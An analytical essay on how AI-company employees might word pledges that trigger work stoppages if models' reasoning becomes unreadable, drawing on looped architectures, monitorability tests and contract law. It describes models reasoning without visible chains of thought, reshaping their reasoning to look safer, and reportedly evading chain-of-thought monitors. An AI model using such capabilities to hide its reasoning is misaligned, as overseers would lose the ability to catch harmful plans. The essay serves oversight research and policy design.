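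The red line is that AI models should keep reasoning in words that people can read. Companies check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful, usually by having another AI model read it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said the investigators had relied heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a September post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and many others in the dispute.

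Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations had written something close to this red line the year before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to "consider the impact" of their decisions on monitorability. A company that considered the impact and went ahead anyway would have done what the paper asked. Employees who wanted to stop work over unreadable reasoning would need firmer wording. It could ban the technique, limit how much unwritten computation a model does, or forbid any further loss of monitorability.

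### How looped layers hide reasoning

A language model passes information through a stack of layers, each of which performs one stage of the calculation. After the last layer it writes a token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and starts again at the first layer. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that today's largest models probably have about 100 layers. A problem that needs more stages than that won't fit into one pass, so since 2024 developers have trained models to write down intermediate results and continue from them. They did this to make models more capable, and as a side effect people could read the reasoning. The intermediate results within a pass are lists of thousands of numbers, which researchers have barely begun to interpret.

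In a looped model, a later layer sends its numbers back to an earlier one, so information goes through some layers several times before the model writes a token. Alexander's example is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only four layers. If layers 2 and 3 form a loop that runs three times, the path is

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

Information passes through eight layers before each token, so the model has a depth of eight. In general,

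depth = layers outside the loop + (layers in the loop × number of passes)

which here is 2 + (2 × 3) = 8. An ordinary transformer with eight separate layers has the same depth.

A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do before it writes something down. Suppose that working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 stages. A model with a depth of 100 must write down intermediate work nine times before it finishes, and a monitor might notice the plan each time. A model with a depth of 1,000 can finish the plan before it writes anything, whether it has 1,000 separate layers or 100 layers that it runs ten times.

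Companies like looping because it saves money. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, 100 layers run twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers while needing less memory. But each extra pass uses computing power that could have produced more tokens, so a company on a fixed budget has a reason to stop after a few passes. Alexander adds that nobody can yet train a model to do all its reasoning in loops.

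### A ban on recurrence

The simplest trigger is a rule about design, under which signatories stop work if their company trains a model that loops its layers. Astra would have triggered it, and people would have had to check only whether the model contained a loop, not judge how dangerous it was.

Four hours after The Information's story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's flagship model of 2023. Some critics then changed their minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, now called it a minor increase in unwritten computation, though he still urged companies to go no further. If he had signed a pledge against recurrence, he would have had to stop work over a model that worried him much less than he had expected.

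The ban would also miss an ordinary transformer with the same depth. Alexander interprets Pachocki as arguing that companies have added layers for years without complaint, and that a rival could have built a model as deep as Astra without a loop. Signatories at that rival would not have been committed to act, even though its model could do as many stages of calculation between tokens as Astra.

Recurrence is also only one way to lose readable reasoning. Korbak (2025) listed four in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Models may drift away from legible English, training may put direct pressure on what they write, training may do so indirectly, or developers may move the reasoning out of words. A ban on recurrence covers only one version of the last.

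If training rewards a model for the content of its chain of thought, the model may learn to write what its graders like and leave the rest out. OpenAI found that it had accidentally put this kind of direct pressure on some models by grading their chains of thought, with no loop involved. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the company's evidence largely but not wholly reassuring.

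The best argument for the ban is that other companies could copy the technique and take it further. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about this precedent than about Astra itself. A company that wants a much deeper ordinary model has to find memory for all the new layers, whereas a company with a loop can run it more times with the layers it already has. A ban would stop companies before going further becomes easy. Signatories would be deliberately accepting an over-inclusive rule, as the Google employees did when they asked for an end to all classified work.

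Even then, the drafters could not just write "recurrent". Korbak, who was still at OpenAI in early September, wrote that the day a leading lab trained a large "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that it had not come. He was discussing a model that the press had just described as using recurrent depth. He presumably meant a model that could reason at great length without writing, while a reporter would reasonably apply the word to any loop. A chain of thought is also a loop, since the model keeps reading its own output. The trigger would have to describe the forbidden loop, for instance as one in which a later layer feeds an earlier one before the model writes its next token.

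Signatories would also have to learn that the loop exists. The public heard about Astra's loop from an anonymous source. Without that leak, signatories at other companies might have kept working, unaware that their pledge's trigger had already been met.

### A limit on depth

A limit on depth applies to the number of layers, whether or not the model is looped. Suppose signatories promised to act if a model's depth exceeded twice GPT-4's. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra would not have triggered this commitment, and neither would a rival's ordinary transformer of the same depth.

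OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Alexander uses 120 for illustration, which would limit Astra to 240. His guess for the example is 180. Employees who knew the true figures could apply the limit in a minute, but everyone else would have to rely on Pachocki's word or an outside auditor's.

Drafters would find it hard to justify any particular number. The cognitive scientist known online as xuan thought critics were overreacting and said she would worry more if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 full passes before each token. With 120 layers, that would be a depth of 12,000. Alexander's imaginary harmful plan took 1,000 stages. A cautious drafter might choose 240 because it is close to current practice. The largest of these numbers is 50 times the smallest, and nobody in the dispute cited a test showing the depth at which monitoring stops working.

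The baseline also has to stay fixed at GPT-4. If each model could be twice as deep as the previous one, a company starting at a depth of 120 could reach 960 in three generations, which is almost the depth of the hypothetical plan.

A fixed limit would still miss changes unrelated to depth. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. A model can therefore get more done in the same number of layers. A model within the limit may also write less. If a company doubles the computation behind each token but keeps total computation the same, the model can write only about half as many tokens, so monitors have about half as much to read.

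### The dismissed researchers' wording

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had led the 2025 paper. In an open letter, they and their colleague Jasmine Wang now asked for something much stronger than considering the impact. They wrote that OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with developments that "further decrease monitorability" as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety.

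Understanding AI reports that the three dispute OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them, and that Korbak believes he was dismissed for his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking. According to KJZZ, OpenAI says in a statement that the three broke its policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

A trigger that used the letter's wording would cover looping, extra layers, accidental grading and techniques not yet invented. Because it would describe what the signatories fear losing, a company could not avoid it by choosing a different design with the same effect. OpenAI's leadership told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ.

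The difficulty is that the wording covers much more than looping. Pachocki gives three reasons for the fall in monitorability, none of them looping. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which companies have to supervise. They are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they need to write less of it down. Before Astra, OpenAI had also warned in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that readable reasoning might not survive continued scaling (training ever larger models with more computing power).

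A November study by OpenAI supports the warning. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, it examined models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones could increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps, partly because they were more capable. If ordinary progress has this effect, nearly every stronger model would meet the trigger. An employee who signed because of looping might have to stop work over a successor that was simply larger. Employees who want a general pause would welcome that, but the pledge would no longer be about readable reasoning, and some of their colleagues would feel misled.

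However, the trigger might not amount to a ban on stronger models. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model that reasoned at length sometimes did as well as a more powerful one that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. A company could then keep improving its products if it paid for longer reasoning. It is uncertain whether this would work for the most capable models. OpenAI instructed Astra to be more monitorable, with no apparent effect.

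The word "developments" raises a question of cause. In September Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and said neither its architecture nor direct pressure on its chain of thought was responsible. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputed this because monitorability had fallen further than the trend in capabilities would predict. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's study in November listed architecture, training methods and attempts to save computing power as causes alongside growing capability. Architecture may have played only a small part. Even so, signatories trying to decide whether looping had reduced Astra's monitorability would have got one answer from OpenAI staff in September and a different one from the company's research in November.

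They might also disagree about whether monitorability had fallen. OpenAI tests monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the model's actions, or both. Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, but monitors that saw only its actions worked better than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from reasoning and actions together.

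Some invented figures show what this definition could hide. Suppose a monitor reading an old model's reasoning catches 90% of misbehaviour, and another watching its actions catches 60%. If they miss cases independently, the chance that at least one catches a given case is

1 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 96%

For a new model, the first monitor falls to 80% and the second rises to 80%. The chance is

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

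The company could truthfully report no decrease even though the reasoning monitor now misses twice as much. Signatories who care about catching harmful actions might accept that, but those who want to know whether a model secretly has bad intentions would not, because a model may have them for a long time without acting on them.

The letter's opening condition leaves another way out. OpenAI's system card for Astra calls the model's underlying alignment, meaning how far its aims match what its developers and users intend, the main protection against harm when the company deploys a model this widely, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. A manager could cite this to argue that the company no longer relies on monitorability. A signatory could reply, also quoting OpenAI accurately, that Pachocki's essay calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether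 its alignment training works.

The company could also say that it got something in return. OpenAI reported that Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The letter has no exception for such a trade. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought, which is weaker evidence if the chain of thought has become less informative.

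OpenAI reported in November that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi thought the company had no apparent plan to fix this, but accepted that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. If employees had pledged in October to act on the letter's wording, some would have considered the trigger met, and others would have asked how many tests showed the change.

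### Measurements that could replace judgement

OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted that OpenAI did not say how it might define the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, called on Pachocki to help set up an industry standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications. Drafters of a pledge could try to supply a number themselves, and three measurements from the dispute are candidates.

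One test measures how much a model can do with no chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models maths problems to answer without written reasoning, and estimated the length of problem they could handle, measured by how long a human would take. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* puts Astra's result at about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes its general capabilities would suggest. This measure is close to what signatories fear, and it applies equally to a loop and to extra layers. But the institute warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. If the true figure were nine minutes, a trigger set at 15 would not have been met. The institute also had limited time and could not finish its tests of how Astra behaves as an agent, which matter more for sabotage than maths problems. Outsiders will have trouble repeating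 the test because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

In another test, cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if Fable 5.1 had succeeded on 20% of tasks, its odds would have been 0.25. Astra's would have been 2.15, a success rate of about 68%, which is 3.4 times as high rather than 8.6. If drafters wrote "eight times better" into a trigger without specifying odds or success rate, people could disagree about whether it had been met.

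The second candidate is control over the chain of thought. Researchers tell a model to follow an instruction in its reasoning, such as solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome", and count how often it obeys. OpenAI worries that a model able to reshape its reasoning could make itself look safer than it is, so a low score is good. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most models scored below 10% in a study released in March. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

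On chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A trigger set at 50% would have separated Astra from its predecessors, but a drafter looking at the March results might well have chosen 10%. Sol would also have exceeded that, as would Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 36.1% in the March study. The trigger also has to specify the length of the reasoning, because models are worse at controlling long chains of thought.

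A high score also doesn't prove danger. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests in OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, and that the researchers treated control as only an indirect sign of risk. A company whose employees walked out over a score of 60.9% could cite that finding in its defense.

Pachocki proposed the third measurement on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

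log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or about 40%. A model that scored 0.76, or about 47%, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities, and a further decline in monitoring, between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

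He wants companies to agree on a limit based partly on this score and not to exceed it until they reach a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Perplexity would make a poor trigger for this red line because it measures capability, not readability. A model that scored 0.69 and wrote out every step of its reasoning would meet a trigger set at 0.70, while one that scored 0.75 and reasoned almost entirely in loops would not. Pachocki accepts that the score doesn't capture what a model gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

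Companies also train and test on different text and divide it into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Microsoft's published score of 0.819 can be compared with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data. That data comes from OpenAI's internal code, which signatories elsewhere cannot inspect. Still, for people who want to limit AI progress as a whole, perplexity has an advantage over the other two measurements because companies already track it closely during training, so they could apply a limit before a model reached anyone.

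### The three wordings applied to six cases

The table assumes that the depth limit is twice GPT-4's depth and that the letter's wording was already in force when each case arose. "Disputed" means that informed signatories could reasonably give different answers from the same evidence.

| Case | Ban on looped layers | Limit on depth | No development that would "further decrease monitorability" |
|---|---|---|---|
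| GPT-6 Astra, with modest looping | Met | Not met, if Pachocki is right | Met for readable reasoning; disputed if actions count too |
| Ordinary transformer as deep as Astra | Not met | Not met | Met if tests show a fall |
| 100 layers run ten times | Met | Met, if GPT-4 had fewer than 500 layers | Almost certainly met |
| Larger model with better pretraining and no extra depth | Not met | Not met | Probably met, if scaling alone reduces monitorability |
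| Accidental grading of the chain of thought | Not met | Not met | Disputed, since OpenAI found little effect |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Met if it loops layers | Depends on its depth | Disputed, since it was harder to monitor only in some tests |

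## Triggers that combine a rule with a standard

The ban on looped layers and the limit on depth give clear answers but miss some of the ways a model's reasoning can become unreadable. The dismissed researchers' wording misses very few, but signatories would argue about whether it covers several cases. Drafters could combine a rule with a standard in a hybrid trigger, using a depth limit for the plain cases and the researchers' phrase for the cases it misses. They can build a hybrid trigger in at least five ways.

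### How much a combination can add

Take the 100 signatories again, of whom 60 must stop work before the company gives way. Suppose a rule covers 70% of the ways in which the company might cross the red line, and that everyone stops work when the company does something the rule covers. The rule alone then succeeds in 70% of crossings. Under an open standard alone, with each signatory 60% likely to judge the trigger met, the chance of reaching 60 was about 54%. If the drafters keep the rule and add the standard for everything the rule misses, the chance is

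0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.54 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%.

The assumption of unanimity under the rule is fairly plausible. In the experiment on household rules, 95% of participants condemned conduct that broke both a rule's words and its purpose. With that much agreement, 60 strikers are practically certain, provided the facts are public and people act on their judgement. The calculation also makes three shakier assumptions: that signatories judge the remaining cases independently, that the company doesn't try to get round the rule, and that the rule doesn't affect how people apply the standard. The table relaxes these three one at a time.

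| What changes | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| A shared influence moves everyone's judgement of the remaining cases up or down by 0.2 | 85% |
| The company steers half of the covered crossings outside the rule | 70% |
| Signatories assume that whatever the rule omits is allowed, so only 50% object in the remaining cases | 71% |
| Signatories use the rule as a guide to the remaining cases, so 70% object | Over 99% |

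The last two rows differ only in how people read the rule, so the drafters need to make clear whether the items in it are examples or limits. The figures also count only real crossings. They leave out mistaken walkouts, which either the rule or the standard can cause when meeting one of them is enough to set off the trigger.

### A list with a catch-all clause

*Catalogs*, by the legal scholars Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), describes a form of law distinct from both rules and standards. A catalog names two or more examples and ends with a general phrase for others of the same kind. Their example is a ban on leaving a "dog, cat, or another pet" alone in a parked car. A court can't excuse somebody who left a dog, whatever the circumstances. It may extend the ban to a hamster but not to an alligator, even if the alligator suffers just as much, because people don't ordinarily keep alligators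 at home for company. The judge decides by whether the new case resembles the listed ones, not by whether extending the ban would do good. Parchomovsky and Stein think this gives people much of the certainty of a rule with less drafting work, while leaving courts room to deal with cases nobody foresaw.

The general phrase is a catch-all clause. A pledge about surveillance might use one like this:

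> We will stop work if the company supplies AI to a government for intercepting private messages, for tracking people by their phones, or for other mass surveillance of the public.

Signatories who learn of a phone-tracking contract don't have to make a judgment, because phone tracking is one of the two listed examples. If the contract is for reading number plates across a city, they compare it with those examples, which is easier than deciding from scratch what counts as mass surveillance.

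A list followed by a general phrase fails when something equally harmful looks different from everything on the list. A District of Columbia statute on dangerous weapons lists items such as pistols, shotguns, butcher knives, razors and blackjacks, then adds a general phrase. After a man beat his wife's head against a toilet bowl, the Court of Appeals held that he had not used a dangerous weapon because nothing on the list was a fixed object, though it accepted that the attack was no less life-threatening than one with a listed weapon. A pledge that listed only releases to customers would have the same weakness after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, since an internal test is not much like a release.

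Merger lawyers try to prevent this with the phrase "without limiting the generality of the foregoing". *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) describes its use in the contract for Pfizer's purchase of Wyeth, a competing drug company. Wyeth promised to use "reasonable best efforts" to preserve its business until the sale closed and, after that phrase, to keep within certain limits, such as spending no more than $50 million on a stake in any one business. The phrase makes it hard for a seller to argue that it has kept the general promise because it has stayed under the caps. Signatories could use the same phrase, but their catch-all clause would then be an open standard again, and the list would give them less help in applying it.

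The items on a short list may also have no obvious common feature. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, more than 100 Google AI employees asked their company to rule out surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. If they had added "or anything similar", the scope of that phrase would depend on what the two items have in common. If both are listed because they threaten civil liberties, the phrase would cover software that predicts who will commit a crime. If both are listed because a machine replaces human judgement in using force, it would cover an AI system that controls nuclear weapons. Colleagues who agreed on both items could therefore disagree about what else the phrase covers.

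### The phrase about bulk data

Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon show how much a single listed item can matter. The company wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that, near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei explained that the government can legally buy Americans' private data, including GPS records, and could then use AI to build profiles of people's movements and loyalties. The phrase was the only line in the contract that exactly matched this fear, and he found the offer very suspicious. Anthropic did not sign, and the Trump administration labelled the company a supply chain risk.

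A specific mention of bought data is useful even in a contract that already rules out mass surveillance. Without it, a government lawyer could argue that surveillance means watching or intercepting, and that analysts who study a file their agency has lawfully bought are doing neither.

Adding an awkward case to a list of examples also changes what the catch-all clause covers. Intercepting messages and tracking phones both involve the government intruding on people to get information. Once the list includes the analysis of bought data, the only feature all three share is that the government uses the information to build up a picture of people's lives on a large scale. The clause then plausibly extends to profiles compiled from public social media posts, which nobody had listed. Drafters who can think of an awkward case that ought to count should therefore list it, and can leave off some of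 the obvious ones.

The other side's reaction to an item is also useful evidence, because a customer who accepts a general ban but objects to one example may well believe that the ban doesn't cover it. Organisers could show managers a draft pledge and see which items they ask to remove. This evidence is limited, though, because the memo is one side's account, written for Anthropic's employees, and the Pentagon may have had other reasons for objecting. It may have feared that the phrase would hamper ordinary intelligence work, or objected in principle to a supplier restricting lawful uses.

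Deleting an item from a draft can leave the text weaker than if nobody had proposed the item. In a 2001 merger case that Choi and Triantis discuss, a Delaware court declined to read an exception for general economic downturns into a contract because the parties could have written one. Readers of a pledge are likely to reason the same way, especially if they know that an earlier draft contained the missing words. If the organisers drop an item to attract more signatories, the company will probably point to the deletion later.

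Choosing the items takes expert knowledge. An engineer who didn't know that governments can legally buy location data would not think to list such purchases. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes writing a framework of red lines for government AI contracts in his own time and having experts in military and surveillance law review it. By his account, nobody at Google evaluated it before the company signed its own Pentagon deal.

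### A standard with presumptions and safe harbours

Instead of listing forbidden acts, drafters can state a standard and then settle some of the cases under it. The November argument over OpenAI's outside evaluators suggests this wording:

> We will stop work if the company fails to give its outside evaluators adequate access. If evaluators cannot read staff messages or choose whom to interview, access is inadequate unless the company shows otherwise. Access is adequate if evaluators have the same permissions as employees who study the same questions.

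The second sentence is a presumption, which the company can try to rebut. The third is a safe harbour, which precisely describes conduct that signatories agree does not meet the trigger. Only cases that fall under neither depend on the word "adequate" alone.

If thezvi is right that OpenAI's evaluators have no access to Slack, signatories could have applied the presumption on the day the company published its terms. OpenAI would have had to explain why the access was adequate without Slack. Under a presumption, doubt about the wording counts against the company, so signatories who want to stay at work must cite evidence that rebuts the presumption.

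Merger contracts have long used this structure. Most large ones contain a "material adverse change" clause, which lets the buyer walk away if the target company's business seriously worsens before the sale closes. "Material" is a standard, but almost all these contracts also list changes that don't count, such as a general economic decline, unless they hurt the target disproportionately. When the retailer Finish Line tried to avoid buying the shoe company Genesco, a Tennessee court found that general economic conditions had caused Genesco's troubles and had not hit it harder than its peers, so the court did not have to decide whether the troubles were material. A good safe harbour similarly settles a dispute without anyone having to interpret the vague term.

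But "disproportionately" is vague as well, and the exceptions tend to multiply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2023) reports that the average definition of a material adverse change has nearly tripled in length over two decades, as lawyers argue over almost every detail in each deal. The author thinks this effort is largely wasted, at least under Delaware law, and that standard clauses would work just as well. Staff at several labs could likewise agree on one text, which would also make it easier to tell whether colleagues elsewhere think the trigger has been met.

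Safe harbours invite the kind of evasion McBarnet found among companies that reorganise their affairs to fit an exemption. A lab could give evaluators the same permissions as its own researchers, then move sensitive discussions to a system those researchers don't use. Safe harbours also go out of date, and an outdated one is worse than an outdated prohibition because it protects conduct that signatories now consider careless. An end date on each one would at least force signatories to review it.

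### Putting numbers beside the words

Drafters can also attach a number to a vague word, so that "a serious risk" becomes "a serious risk (more than 5%)". Psychologists have tested this on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives official meanings to terms such as "very likely" (a probability above 90%) and "unlikely" (below 33%).

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences, most of them straight from an IPCC report, and give the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each was meant to convey. Of those given no guidance, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%. Of those who could click a button to see the official table defining the terms, only 6% did. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion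 of communication", in which people assume that everybody understands such words as they do. Signatories who agreed on "a serious risk" might not discover that they meant different things until the company had acted.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports a larger study that put the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". It had almost 11,000 respondents from 24 countries, tested in 17 languages. According to the summary in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), readers who saw the numbers beside the words came closer to the official meanings than readers who had only the table. They also distinguished the terms better, gave narrower ranges, and agreed more across languages. Drafters should therefore put a definition inside the trigger, since signatories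 may not look it up in an appendix.

Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the official meanings, even when they saw the figures. Budescu suggested to them that some readers' own views on the climate may have influenced their estimates. Employees of an AI company will have stronger views about AI than most people have about the Greenland ice sheet, so their estimates may be influenced even more.

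Applying a trigger is easier in one way than the task in the experiments, because signatories only have to judge whether the risk is above a threshold. Two signatories who put the chance of a serious accident at 15% and 40% would both agree that it is above 10%. But signatories have to make their own estimates, whereas the volunteers only had to interpret somebody else's. A number can define "serious risk", but it doesn't help anyone work out how risky a release is.

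In every sample, people also took the IPCC's terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Suppose a pledge requires signatories to act unless a catastrophe is "very unlikely", and the drafters mean a chance below 10%. A signatory who takes the phrase to mean anything up to 30% would stay at work when the chance was 20%. Budescu recommends moving the official boundaries to where most people already place them. In Australian and British samples, boundaries based on everyday usage raised the rate of agreement from 26% to around 40%. Organisers could ask prospective signatories what they understand by a phrase before choosing the number to print beside it.

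### A number that starts a review

In a third kind of text, a number decides when people must look at the evidence, and their judgement decides what happens next. For readable reasoning, it could draw on the UK AI Security Institute's test of what models can do without writing anything down:

> If the institute estimates that a model can solve, without writing down its reasoning, problems that take a person 15 minutes, five named reviewers will decide within 14 days whether the company can still monitor the model adequately. We will stop work if three or more decide it cannot.

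The estimate of 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra would have triggered a review. The reviewers could then have considered the institute's warning that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. If the trigger had been the number alone, signatories would have had to stop work because of an estimate that the testers doubted.

A false alarm leads only to a review, so the drafters can set the threshold low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm goes off for 95% of models that cross the red line and 30% of harmless models, and that the reviewers reach the right answer 80% of the time. The table compares this combination with using the rule or the standard alone.

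| What decides | Real crossings that lead to a strike | Harmless models that lead to a strike |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 95% | 30% |
| Reviewers alone, looking at every model | 80% | 20% |
| The number, then the reviewers | 76% | 6% |

Requiring both the number and the standard to be met cuts needless strikes to a fifth of what the number alone would cause, but signatories also miss more real crossings. This suits people who have promised something drastic, such as resigning. Those who have promised a one-day stoppage would probably do better with the number alone.

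Merger lawyers could use numbers to define when a buyer may walk away, since share prices and earnings are easy to check. Commentators have urged them to do so since the attacks of September 2001, but they have mostly kept the vague clause. Choi and Triantis argue that this may be the right choice, and not just because vague wording saves drafting time. Earnings can fall at a sound company and hold up at a failing one. Under a vague clause, a seller whose buyer has walked away must decide whether to pay for a lawsuit. Sellers who know their business is sound expect to win and will sue, while those who know it isn't may decide it isn't worth the money. The cost of litigation therefore helps to separate the two groups, if it is neither too small nor too large compared with the sum at stake.

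A pledge has no court, but the reviewers could ask the company to open its records and treat a refusal as evidence against it. Suppose a walkout would cost the company $50 million, and opening the records would cost it $10 million in delay and lost secrecy. If the company knows its model is safe and thinks it has a 90% chance of convincing the reviewers, it gains on average

0.9 × 50 − 10 = $35 million

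by cooperating. If it knows the model is dangerous and gives itself a 10% chance, cooperating loses it $5 million on average, so it refuses. The refusal is informative only if opening the records costs between $5 million and $45 million. Below that range both companies would cooperate, and above it neither would.

The merger cases also show how hard such judgements are. In 2001 a Delaware court ruled that a 64% fall in quarterly earnings was not a material adverse change, and when Choi and Triantis wrote in 2010, the Delaware courts had never found one. That changed in 2018, when a judge released the German company Fresenius from a $4.75 billion agreement to buy the drug maker Akorn (Hwang 2022, *Collaborative Intent*). The opinion ran to 246 pages, and five reviewers with 14 days will not produce anything so thorough. Adams Drafting's *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius*, which points out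 the opinion's length, advises lawyers to be vague only when they can't be specific.

Buyers still benefited from the clause in the years when they always lost in Delaware. After the investment firm Lone Star claimed a material adverse change at the lender Accredited Home Lenders, the two sides settled and cut the price from about $400 million to $295 million. Signatories might similarly win concessions during a review that never ends in a strike. They have less bargaining power, though, because a buyer, unlike them, could threaten to ask a judge for a binding decision.

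A number that only triggers a review also does less harm when it goes out of date. Once ordinary progress pushes every new model past 15 minutes, the five volunteers will have too many reviews to do, but nobody will be obliged to resign.

### A standard that turns into rules

Drafters who don't yet know what to forbid can begin with a standard and make it more precise as they learn:

> We will stop work if the company seriously weakens its safety testing. Every three months a panel will publish its rulings on each major release, and those rulings become part of this pledge. The pledge ends on 30 June 2027 unless we sign it again.

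Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar path for governments in *From Principles to Rules*. They advise policymakers to start mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure, to have regulators and outside bodies closely monitor compliance, and to move towards specific rules over time. They base this advice on seven assumptions and accept that people who reject them might prefer more rules from the start.

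Some of the assumptions also hold for a pledge. The risks are changing fast, safety practices are immature, and companies' incentives differ from the public's. Other assumptions fit a pledge less well. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Five hundred signatories acting separately are probably worse at judging, because they have to reach the same conclusion and nobody can order the company to hand over documents. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires, but in a pledge much of the uncertainty falls on employees who are risking their jobs. The case for starting with a standard is therefore much weaker if the pledge has no panel.

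Standards often become more precise without anyone planning it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that rules and standards converge in use. People who apply a standard many times settle on rules of thumb, and people who apply a strict rule make exceptions when it gives an absurd result. He called the first tendency "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (Schauer 2005). Rulification does little to make a pledge more precise if the pledge applies only once. Exceptions take less time to develop, because signatories who are frightened of losing their jobs can invent one on the day.

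Quarterly rulings would give the panel practice on releases that nobody intends to strike over. Parchomovsky and Stein describe how a catalog grows this way, as each case a court adds gives later courts another example to compare with. Signatories and the company would both learn how the panel thinks, and signatories who disliked the rulings could leave before an incident.

The expiry date limits how long outdated thresholds stay in force, and it gives the panel an occasion to combine its rulings into one text before there are too many to remember. But some signatories drop out at each renewal. If 90% sign again each time and no one new joins, 59 of the original 100 remain after five renewals, one short of the number needed for a successful strike. With renewals every six months, that takes two and a half years.

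With an expiry date, the company also knows when its staff will be least committed. Managers could delay a controversial release until the week after the pledge expires, or offer bonuses the week before. The organisers can reduce this risk by keeping the old pledge in force until enough people have signed the new one, although some signatories will feel that they agreed to be bound only until the original date.

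### A rule with an anti-avoidance clause

Drafters who are fairly sure what to forbid, and worry mainly about evasion, can write a rule and extend it to conduct that gets round it:

> We will stop work if the company releases a model that scores 80 or more on the named test without a published outside evaluation, or if it gives the public much the same thing by other means.

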